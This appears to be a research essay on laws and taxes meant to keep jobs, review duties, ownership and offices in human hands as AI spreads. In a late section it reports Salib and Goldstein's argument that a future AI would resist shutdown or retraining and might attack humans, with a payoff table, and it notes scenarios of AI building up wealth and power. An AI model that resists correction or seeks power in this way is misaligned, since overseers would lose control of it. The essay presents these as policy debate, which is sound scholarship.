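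Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora, an American company, began running them between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. An old federal safety rule was also an unintended obstacle, because it requires the driver of a broken-down truck to set out warning triangles on the road. In October 2025 federal regulators gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead. California's motor vehicle department proposed rules in 2025 that would allow heavy driverless trucks on the state's roads, where unions had twice tried to require a person in such trucks.

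### What if the safety reason disappears?

A union that asks a city to delay driverless cars until they are proven safe has more or less agreed to accept them after that. If the safety evidence keeps improving, the union must argue directly for protecting jobs or find another reason to oppose the cars.

American courts disagree about whether protecting jobs is enough to justify a law. In 2013 a federal appeals court sided with monks who made coffins and struck down a Louisiana rule that only licensed funeral directors could sell them. The court held that protecting an industry from competition was not in itself a legitimate purpose. Another appeals court had upheld a very similar Oklahoma rule in 2004, partly because it considered such protection an ordinary part of state politics. A rule that protects jobs without a safety reason might therefore be upheld in one state but struck down in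 another.

It can also survive for decades if few people want to challenge it. In 1949, station owner Irving Reingold opened a large self-service petrol station in New Jersey and undercut his rivals by about three cents a gallon. The rivals reportedly shot at his station, then turned to the legislature, which banned self-service petrol that year as a fire-safety measure. Stations that break the ban still face a fine of $50 to $250 for a first offence and up to $500 after that.

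Oregon passed its own ban in 1951. Its legislators later wrote a long list of justifications into the statute, including fire, toxic fumes, the difficulties of elderly and disabled drivers, and slipping on Oregon's wet pavements. The list also mentioned unemployment among young people.

By the 1980s, most other American drivers were filling their own tanks and causing few fires, so the main safety argument had become very weak, but the bans continued. Oregon's voters rejected self-service in a 1982 referendum, and in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, nearly three quarters of New Jersey residents said they preferred to have someone else pump their petrol.

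Bans on self-service petrol lasted partly because they cost each driver little. The economist Vitor Melo estimated that when Oregon allowed self-service in its less populated counties in 2018, prices there fell by about 4.4 cents a gallon. Someone who buys 500 gallons a year would save $22, which is too little to prompt much political opposition. New Jersey drivers had even less reason to notice the cost, because until 2016 the state had one of the lowest petrol taxes in the country and its petrol was often cheaper than its neighbours'.

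Banning self-service at petrol stations preserves some jobs, though fewer than supporters may hope. Basker, Foster and Klimek studied American petrol stations from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service ones. Even a complete ban preserves only that difference, and the jobs are not well paid.

Oregon relaxed its ban on self-service fuel in stages. It allowed self-service at night in rural areas from 2016 and at any hour from 2018. Officials suspended the ban across the state during the pandemic and again during a heat wave, and drivers managed without attendants. Station owners complained that they couldn't find enough attendants, and some had to close pumps. In 2023 Oregon legalised self-service statewide, but stations in the more populous counties must still staff at least half their pumps and charge the same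 price at both kinds of pump. New Jersey's station owners also struggled to hire and asked for a similar change in 2022, but the legislature didn't pass it. New Jersey is now the only state that bans self-service entirely.

Driverless taxis are a harder case for protection. Melo estimates that the petrol rule adds about 50 cents to a 12-gallon fill, compared with $8 for each trip with a Minneapolis monitor. Riders would notice the extra $8, and companies like Waymo have far more to gain from repeal than any petrol station did. Petrol attendants were also unusual in being replaced by their own customers, who did the work for free but no better, and many customers were glad to stay in the car.

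The labour shortage that ended Oregon's ban on self-service petrol may not recur if AI takes over a large share of other work. Employers would easily find monitors or attendants, and station owners would lose their best argument for repeal. More voters would have a relative who needed the job. Political demand to keep human drivers could grow even as the safety argument for them became very weak, and voters would have to decide how many avoidable crashes to accept in exchange for keeping those jobs.

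## Can a rule that requires a human be evaded?

A New Jersey inspector can check whether a petrol station obeys the self-service ban by watching who pumps the petrol. It is much harder to tell who wrote a legal brief or decided to refuse an insurance claim. A qualified person can hold the post and sign the work while AI does almost all of it.

A rule that requires a human can be evaded in two ways. An employer can have someone approve an AI's decisions but not give that person the time or information to question them. Or a person who meets the rule, such as a licensed lawyer, can hand the work to AI without saying so, much as Indian manufacturers sold power-loom saris as handloom-made. Whether people do either depends mainly on how much they gain and how likely others are to notice.

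### What the law asks of the reviewer

In August 2026 Khan sorted American laws and bills that require human review into four kinds, which ask progressively more of the person.

| Kind | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Take some part in the decision | A 2025 Virginia law requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions |
| Worker in command | Control the AI, with power to reject or change its output | A 2026 California bill would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override AI |
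| Heavier weight for human evaluation | Gather or weigh evidence apart from the AI's output | A 2026 Washington bill would stop schools from disciplining pupils over an AI score without an independent human investigation |
| Protected tasks | Do the task | A 2026 Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, such as triage and care plans |

A single click can satisfy the simplest kind of law that requires a human. Khan notes that some bills even exempt a business from disclosing that it used AI if a human reviews the document at all.

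The right to override AI is more useful, but workers also have to be able to use it without being penalized. A nurse who misses a target every time they question the software will soon question it less. An early version of the California bill would have banned performance measures that pressure workers to accept the AI's output, but that part was removed.

A rule that reserves the task itself for a human leaves an employer the least room to evade it. Even so, a nurse who is required to write every care plan can have AI write it and then sign it.

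### California's SB 947

Khan put California's SB 947, which covers dismissals and discipline at work, in the third group. At that stage, the bill would have required a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The version that Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 requires less.

From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies "primarily" on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person can consult supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witnesses. But the law also allows a review based only on the data the system used.

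Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because their scanner recorded long gaps between parcels. A manager could check the same scanner records and approve the dismissal without learning that the conveyor belt had broken down. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that the reviewer will need to look at evaluations, files and interviews. An employer who follows that advice will do more than the text of the rule requires.

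The law bars the employer from using the system's output if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. However, the law sets no minimum time for the review and requires no training.

The employer must give the employee a written notice stating that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. In a legal dispute, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it either followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. This helps workers, who could hardly prove how a manager reached a decision.

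But the notice goes only to employees whose employer admits to relying primarily on the system. If the employer decides, rightly or wrongly, that the manager made the decision, it sends no notice, and the employee may never learn that a system was involved. Earlier drafts let workers sue for damages themselves, but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A union contract can also waive the law if the contract offers its own protection from management by algorithm.

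### A second per denial

The best-documented case of nominal review predates the current AI laws. Many American states require an insurance company's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Cigna's software flagged tests that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and the company's doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

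That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims was cheaper. The duty to involve a doctor had therefore protected patients by making refusal expensive, even if the doctor never objected to one. Once a doctor's signature cost almost nothing, refusing small claims became profitable. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse another 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim.

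Patients couldn't see any of this. They received a letter with a doctor's name on it, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal. Reporters learned how many seconds doctors spent on each case by obtaining the company's monthly scorecards. A regulator with the power to demand such records could learn this without a leak.

### Do reviewers change the outcome?

Reviewers with plenty of time still tend to follow AI advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview for a job, with four minutes for each choice. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The advice sometimes swayed even people who thought it was poor.

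Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School gave people logic puzzles and optional access to a chatbot secretly set to give some wrong answers. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports that people working alone got about 46% right. People with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

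A 20-cent bonus and instant feedback on each answer led people to reject 42% of wrong advice, up from 20%. But real reviewers seldom get such feedback. For example, a manager who approves an unfair dismissal may never learn that it was unfair.

An employer can also weaken a human review by making approval quicker than objection, without telling anyone to approve everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

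Expertise only partly protects people from following a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system had been right on all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

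Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer too much to automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which they did and four in which they didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. In the studies where experts did something close to their real job, over-reliance was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors who had an AI assessment wrote almost the same notes as doctors who didn't. This suggests that they weren't copying the AI, though the notes would also look alike if the doctors and the AI mostly agreed.

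Professionals with a reputation at stake probably review AI's work when their employer lets them. Cigna's doctors were professionals too, but Cigna tracked how many cases they cleared.

Getting reviewers to change more outcomes may make decisions worse. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and that they mostly make things worse by detaining more people and treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Hoffman and colleagues, cited in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), found that more frequent exceptions to the results of a hiring test were associated with worse hires. If AI is more accurate than the reviewer, a reviewer who rarely objects adds little besides the cost of a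 salary, and one who often objects does harm. A reviewer may still be worth having to prevent a rare disaster, or because people want to be able to argue their case to a human. But a legislature that wants human control for its own sake should expect more mistakes.

Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. He argues that rules against "solely" automated decisions encourage agencies to add a superficial human check, since any human involvement meets the letter of the rule. SB 947 partly avoids this by placing extra duties on employers who rely "primarily" on a system. Seven of the 41 policies called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely, and Green doubts that reviewers could meet the usual conditions for it. He adds that a human check makes bad software look safe and shifts the blame for its errors onto junior staff. He would instead require an agency to show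 evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses the software.

Employers who want genuine review know roughly how to get it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, asking them to give reasons whether they agree or disagree, limiting their workload and auditing a sample of their approvals. Regulators could also borrow from airport security, where software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that the screeners are looking. Most of these steps slow the reviewer down, though, and a thorough review can cost nearly as much as having a person make the decision, so the employer loses most of the saving from using AI.

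### When secret use pays

Suppose one of the town's tutors teaches online, in writing. Besides their own lessons, they sell 1,000 hours a year that the AI teaches in their name. Families pay $60 an hour and the AI costs $10, so the tutor gains $50 an hour, or $50,000 a year.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard analysis of such choices in 1968. If $G$ is the gain from cheating, $p$ the chance of being caught and $F$ the penalty, cheating pays when

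$$G > pF.$$

With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $50,000 / 0.05, or $1 million. Few tutors could pay that, and an American court might well strike it down as an excessive fine. If the largest penalty the town can realistically collect is $100,000, it needs to catch more than half of all cheats.

Losing the right to teach can be a much bigger penalty than a fine. Suppose the tutor also teaches 1,000 hours a year honestly, has 20 years left before retirement and could earn only $10 an hour elsewhere. A lifetime ban would cost them $50 an hour for 20 years, or $1 million, which is just about enough to deter cheating. In practice the deterrent is somewhat weaker, because people value money now more than money in 20 years. A human-only rule therefore partly enforces itself by making the job worth more, which gives the tutor more to lose, though the threat of a ban does little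 to deter a tutor who is about to retire.

SB 947 looks weak by the same test. If a proper review takes a manager three hours at $60 an hour, the employer saves $180 by skipping it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so skipping the review saves money on average unless the chance of being caught is above 36%. The employer also risks punitive damages, legal fees and an order to take the worker back, which probably deter more than the $500.

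Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, so detection matters more than the size of the penalty. Becker's condition doesn't reflect this difference, because it treats a small chance of a huge penalty as equal to a large chance of a small one.

### What a witness can see

In chess, good detection of computer help depends on supervising players in person. Computers have been better than the best players since the late 1990s, and a phone can now beat the world champion, yet people still make a living at the game. In over-the-board chess, players sit in front of an arbiter, who can search them and take their phones. In 2019, officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet. The international chess federation banned him for six years and took away his title.

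Online chess has no arbiter in the room, and cheating is far more common there than in person. Chess.com, the largest site, said in 2022 that four players in the world's top 100 had confessed to cheating on it. The site can at least compare every move with the one a computer would have played. It also gets help from losing players, who have good reason to report a suspicious opponent.

If an AI teaches a child as well as a person would, the family has no reason to complain. Only honest tutors lose, and they can't see their rivals' lessons.

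Prose can't be checked against a set of correct answers either. American judges have mostly caught lawyers using AI because it invented cases. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief with fictitious citations. As AI makes fewer such mistakes, careless lawyers will become harder to catch, and California's new rule for lawyers will become harder to enforce.

Early software for detecting AI writing was unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, after it had caught only 26% of AI text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The same year, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. The best detectors are now much better. Jabarian and Imas tested several in 2025 and found that one, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on longer passages, while an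 open-source detector flagged a large share of human writing. Computer code is harder to judge. Pan and colleagues tested five detectors on it in 2024, and all did poorly.

Even a good detector is weak grounds for a ruinous penalty. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 briefs, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will correctly flag 45 briefs and wrongly flag nine or ten, so about one in six accused lawyers is innocent. A detector also examines only the wording, so it can't tell whether a lawyer who wrote the text got the whole argument from AI.

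Detectors are more useful for measuring how many people break a rule than for proving that a particular person did. ICLR, a large AI research conference, required peer reviewers to disclose any use of AI. Pangram estimated in November 2025 that AI had written about a fifth of the conference's reviews. How organisers could enforce such policies is still an open question, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

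Many employees hide their use of AI even when no law forbids it. In a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, more than half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to concealing it or presenting its output as their own. They may have good reason to if using AI makes them look bad. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers knew that the AI's advice was right 85% of the time, but they took it less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. This also suggests that visible monitoring changes behaviour, at least while people think using AI reflects badly on them.

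Employers could supervise other work in person, as over-the-board chess is supervised. Some universities have already gone back to handwritten and oral exams. A supervisor paid $20 an hour to watch ten people would add $2 to the cost of each worker's hour, which is little compared with a gap of $50. But the supervisor would have to take away the workers' devices, which most of the new laws deliberately let them use. Anyone in a California classroom can see that a human is standing at the front, but not whether that person or an AI decided what to teach.

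## Can limits on what AI may own or hold keep institutions in human hands?

Under a status rule, AI may write the novel, run the warehouse or pick the investments, but only a person or a company may hold the copyright, the bank account or the seat on the board. Officials enforcing the rule don't have to find out who did the work, and they can usually check who the holder is in a register. Supporters hope that people who keep the legal positions will also keep the wealth and authority that come with them, even after AI has taken over most of the tasks.

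### Human authors and inventors

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said a machine had made autonomously. He listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as just the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author.

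A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes, so the court looked at the rest of the Act, where some provisions make no sense for a machine. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Thaler pointed out that a company can legally be the author of what its staff create, but the court answered that a human still has to create the work. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, though it could still take up the question in another case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

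The ruling left the picture without a copyright owner, so anyone may copy it. It didn't move an asset from a machine to a person, because Thaler wanted the copyright for himself.

He had already lost a similar fight over patents when he named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. An American appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2023. South Africa, which doesn't examine whether an invention deserves a patent, granted him one. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says the US Supreme Court's latest refusal ends, at least for now, Thaler's efforts to win protection for what AI makes.

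A person who uses AI can still get an American patent if they conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working thing. The US Patent Office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. If AI proposes a molecule and a chemist merely notices that it looks promising, the chemist may not qualify as the inventor. But examiners generally take the applicant's word for who the inventor was, so the person most likely to find out is a rival who obtains the laboratory records in a lawsuit.

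### How little human work restores copyright

Suppose a publisher expects an AI-written novel to earn $50,000 with copyright and $10,000 without it, because rivals would sell copies for almost nothing. The publisher would pay up to $40,000 to involve a human author. This gives people a market advantage without subsidies or inspectors.

But the publisher will pay far less if a small human contribution is enough and plenty of people can supply it. Under the Copyright Office's January 2025 guidance, it can be enough to add original text or to change or arrange AI material creatively, but writing prompts generally isn't. The Office had refused to register a prize-winning picture by Jason Allen, who had used at least 624 prompts and would not give up his claim to the AI-generated parts. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image built up through about 35 AI-generated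 edits, because a person had chosen and arranged the pieces.

If a freelancer can do enough for $600, the publisher pays $600, because if that freelancer asks for $40,000, another will accept $600.

Copyright in a work that combines human and AI material is also narrower. The US Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with AI-generated pictures, but not the individual pictures. A publisher that wants to stop people copying any part of a novel still needs a person to write most of it, or to claim that they did. Applicants must disclose AI material unless it is trivial. Thaler's application failed because he disclosed the machine's role, but the fine for knowingly lying is at most $2,500.

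The advantage matters most for books, music and images, whose owners earn money from copies. The owner of an AI tutor that writes a new lesson for each child loses little if anyone may copy past lessons, and can keep the software itself secret.

### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, including human beings, companies and cities. AI systems are not legal persons under American law, and several states have acted to keep it that way. Idaho passed the first such law, which also covers AI, in 2022, after its sponsor warned of orangutans with rights and trees that own themselves (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Utah bars government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it (Utah Code, 2024, *Legal personhood restricted*). Its definition of personhood includes the rights of companies, so the state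 can't give AI even the limited status that a company has.

Tennessee passed its version in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts North Dakota as a fourth state, but Liebman points out that its legislators removed the ban and passed only a general definition of "person".

These laws change very little for now, because AI didn't have such rights before. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person later. The laws don't address whether AI may run a company. In Utah, for example, a company can let an AI system make every decision about a warehouse that the AI isn't allowed to own.

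Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would close part of that gap. It would void any appointment of an AI system as a director, officer or manager. It would also bar AI from owning property and attribute anything the AI generates or manages to the "person" responsible for it, though the bill's definition of a person includes companies. The bill had had three committee hearings and no recorded vote by August 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page, and TechNet opposed it. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. The bill lapses if it doesn't pass by the end of the year.

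### Offices that only people may hold

Much of what Ohio's bill would require of directors is already law elsewhere. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human. A British company needs at least one human director.

Some other kinds of business have looser rules. A Delaware limited liability company, for example, can have another company as its manager. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up such a company in some states, bind it in its founding agreement to follow an AI's decisions, and then leave, so that no human owned or ran it. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

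In the United States, age and citizenship requirements rule out an AI president or member of Congress. China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. In 2025, Albania's prime minister announced an AI "minister" for public contracts, but the president's decree made the prime minister responsible for it, so legal authority stayed with a human.

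That authority may mean little in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which politicians still formally make decisions but depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

### A company with one human director

Suppose Ohio's bill is law, and Ana owns all the shares in a company that sells AI tutoring. Ben is the only director. The AI recommends prices, suppliers and payments. It makes 480 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one a minute, and Ben approves them all. The company makes $2 million a year before paying Ben's $60,000 salary.

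The company holds title to the computers and the cash, and Ana owns the company. The AI owns nothing, however much it earns.

Ana therefore gets $1.94 million a year before tax and Ben gets $60,000. The tutors the AI replaced get nothing, and a status rule doesn't change that. Ana could also leave her shares to a foundation whose only purpose is to expand the business, with human trustees who always follow the AI's advice. No person would then be entitled to the profits, even though people would still hold every legal position.

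If the AI gives a child dangerous advice, the bill would make the company responsible as the AI's owner, so the family could sue it. Nobody could shift the blame to software that has no money. But the company might not have enough money either, and shareholders normally don't have to pay a company's debts. The family could try to collect from Ana personally if, for example, she had deliberately kept the company short of funds to avoid paying damages. Ben might be liable for poor supervision, but he couldn't pay much on his salary.

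The AI makes almost all the decisions, since Ben's review is only nominal. The bill would require "proper oversight" of AI that could affect people's welfare, but it sets no minimum time or staffing for that oversight. Ana has more real power than Ben because she can replace the AI or close the business, and the AI has no legal right to stop her. She is less likely to use that power if switching to human managers would turn her $2 million profit into a loss.

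The status rule therefore keeps ownership with humans, at least on paper, and ensures that someone other than the AI is liable. It also preserves people's power to stop the AI in an emergency, but it doesn't spread the income or give people control of everyday decisions.

### Restricting what AI may own or trade

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets and AI participation in markets, as part of a plan to keep people from losing influence as AI replaces them. One reason to worry about AI ownership is that an AI system has no retirement to pay for and no children to divide its estate. If it owned $1 million and reinvested all its returns at 10% a year, it would have about $117 million after 50 years.

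Banning AI from owning property would disrupt almost nothing today, because AI doesn't legally own anything. Keeping AI out of markets would be far more disruptive. Software already places most of the trades on American stock exchanges, and a strict ban would also stop an AI assistant from booking a flight.

Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it. They also propose measuring how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. In Ana's company, those figures would show how much AI decides and spends, while the register of directors shows only Ben's name.

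### Would AI be safer with property rights?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for almost the opposite policy. They are concerned with future AI that can make long-term plans and has goals its makers didn't intend. The company that owns such a system has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has strong reason to resist, because either would prevent it from achieving its goals.

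They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The first number in each pair is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

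Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find that it works only with some payoffs. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right produces peace. The AI would also find it hard to trust such a right, because the right burdens humans and they could later take it away.

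Their solution is to let AI make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in exchange for a cancer treatment. Neither side could rely on a contract that simply forbade destroying the other, since a victim who no longer exists can't sue. But many small deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. In a simplified version, suppose future trade is worth $V$ to each side and is possible only if neither attacks. A surprise attack on a peaceful partner no longer pays once

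$$3000 + V > 5000,$$

that is, once $V$ is more than 2,000. Even then, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so fear could start a conflict that neither side wants. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would leave many routes to disaster open.

Property would also give an AI something to lose if it broke the law. AI Frontiers suggests that a court could fine the AI or cut off its access to computing power, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether such penalties would change how AI behaves.

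Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and other critics worry that giving AIs rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that company-style rights don't create this problem, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. This only partly answers the worry, because dissolving a company ends its legal existence but doesn't stop its software, which may be running on computers in another country. And if a state can easily cancel an AI's rights, the AI has less reason to rely on them, which weakens the case for peace through trade.

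Wealth is a harder problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal. AI Frontiers warns that a capable AI could use property and contract rights to build up money and political power at everyone else's expense, though it adds that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without those rights. The proposal also depends on people still having something that AI wants. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to preserve some of the value of human labour for longer than many people think, but the clerk's wage fell to almost nothing once AI time was cheap. People could still trade the land, energy and computing power they own, but an AI with property rights could buy those too. Once it could supply itself, $V$ would shrink and the AI would have less reason to keep the peace.

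The case for giving today's systems these rights is therefore weak, and AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, agrees that current language models probably shouldn't have legal status. The argument over future systems is much less settled. Yet The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that none of the state laws and bills it examined had an expiry date. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again to keep a ban. AI Frontiers would prefer narrower bans, such as those on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. A ban on bank accounts would do more than a general declaration about personhood to stop an AI building up its own wealth, but Ana's AI could still spend the company's money with Ben's approval.

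## Can taxes and redistribution do what protection cannot?

A tax could pass some of Ana's $1.94 million a year to the tutors her company's AI replaced, which a status rule can't do. A government could tax AI to slow its spread, pay employers to keep people, or redistribute the profits without slowing AI. Most of the detailed economic research is about taxes that slow the adoption of machines, usually factory robots, and it supports a rate of around 5%.

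### Why the best robot tax is so small

Suppose a clerk earns $25 an hour and an engineer earns $100. A government that wants to help clerks could top up the income of anyone who earns $1,000 a week, which is what the clerk makes in 40 hours. But the tax office sees only what people earn, not what they could earn, so the engineer can work ten hours, make $1,000 and collect the top-up too. A larger top-up makes this more tempting, which limits how much the government can do for clerks through the income tax.

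When robots replace clerks and help engineers, the gap between clerks' and engineers' wages widens. A tax on robots narrows it a little, say to $26 and $98. The clerk needs less help, and the engineer has to work slightly longer to earn a clerk's income and qualify for the same help. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, justify a robot tax for similar reasons. If the government could set a separate tax rate for each kind of work, the best robot tax in their theory would be zero, because the government could let firms use whatever was cheapest and then redistribute the income.

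They calculated the best tax from estimates of how industrial robots changed pay at each level of the American wage scale between 1990 and 2007. It was 4.28% of a robot's price, or 6.42% under the assumption that gave the highest figure. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, gives a range of 1% to 3.7% for the version that a journal later published.

Chinese imports affected relative wages about as much as robots did, but Americans spent far more on them, so each dollar of imports had a smaller effect and the best tariff was only 0.07%. Spending on AI is already far larger than what American firms spent on robots in 2007. Unless AI also widens pay gaps far more than robots did, the same reasoning implies a smaller tax on AI than on robots. In a simplified version of the model, the best tax falls as machines improve, even though inequality rises, partly because each extra machine changes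 relative wages less.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) find that the best robot tax is temporary. In their model, people choose between routine and non-routine work before starting their careers and can't switch later. The best plan taxes robots at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. After that, the workers who chose before the plan began have retired, and the tax drops to zero. Keeping it would make routine work more attractive to young people who can still choose non-routine work.

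This plan works only if the government keeps its word. By 2048 there will be a new group of routine workers who can't switch, and the government will want to help them by bringing the tax back. If young people expect that, fewer of them will train for the other job.

The argument for dropping the tax also assumes that routine workers can train for another job. The robots in that argument replace routine workers and make everyone else more valuable, but AI may replace people in the jobs that routine workers would train for. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider moving to manual ones. That may happen only once AI can do a wide range of cognitive work, so in their model improvements in AI can justify a tax.

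Either way, these taxes are far too small to keep the tutors in work. A 5% tax raises the price of the town's AI tutor from $10 to $10.50, but it took a 500% tax to raise it to the human tutors' price.

### Buying time for people who can't borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that a government has reason to slow automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. A worker who loses a job to a machine may expect to earn a decent wage again in a few years, after retraining. Until then they need to borrow, but banks seldom lend to unemployed people against a future salary, so a dollar is worth much more to them now than it will be later. The firm that installs the machine ignores this and discounts its future profits at the ordinary interest rate, so it automates too soon.

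In their model, fitted to American data, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. It slows automation, so that half of it takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption. By the same measure, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, but society as a whole gains 0.20%.

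Cash could do the same for displaced workers. The government would have to give the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000. Beraja and Zorzi put the total at orders of magnitude more than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports.

But the argument holds only if the worker's income recovers. If AI also takes the job they retrained for, the loss is permanent, and a loan would only add debt. Delay would still help some workers, since six more years of work could carry a 59-year-old to retirement, but a 25-year-old would face the same problem at 31.

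Governments have barely tried taxing automation. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea cut its tax credits for automation, that Nevada put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and that Geneva's cantonal parliament proposed taxing automated checkouts. They also cite evidence that the American tax system favours automation. Removing that advantage would be a smaller first step than a new tax.

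### Paying employers to keep people

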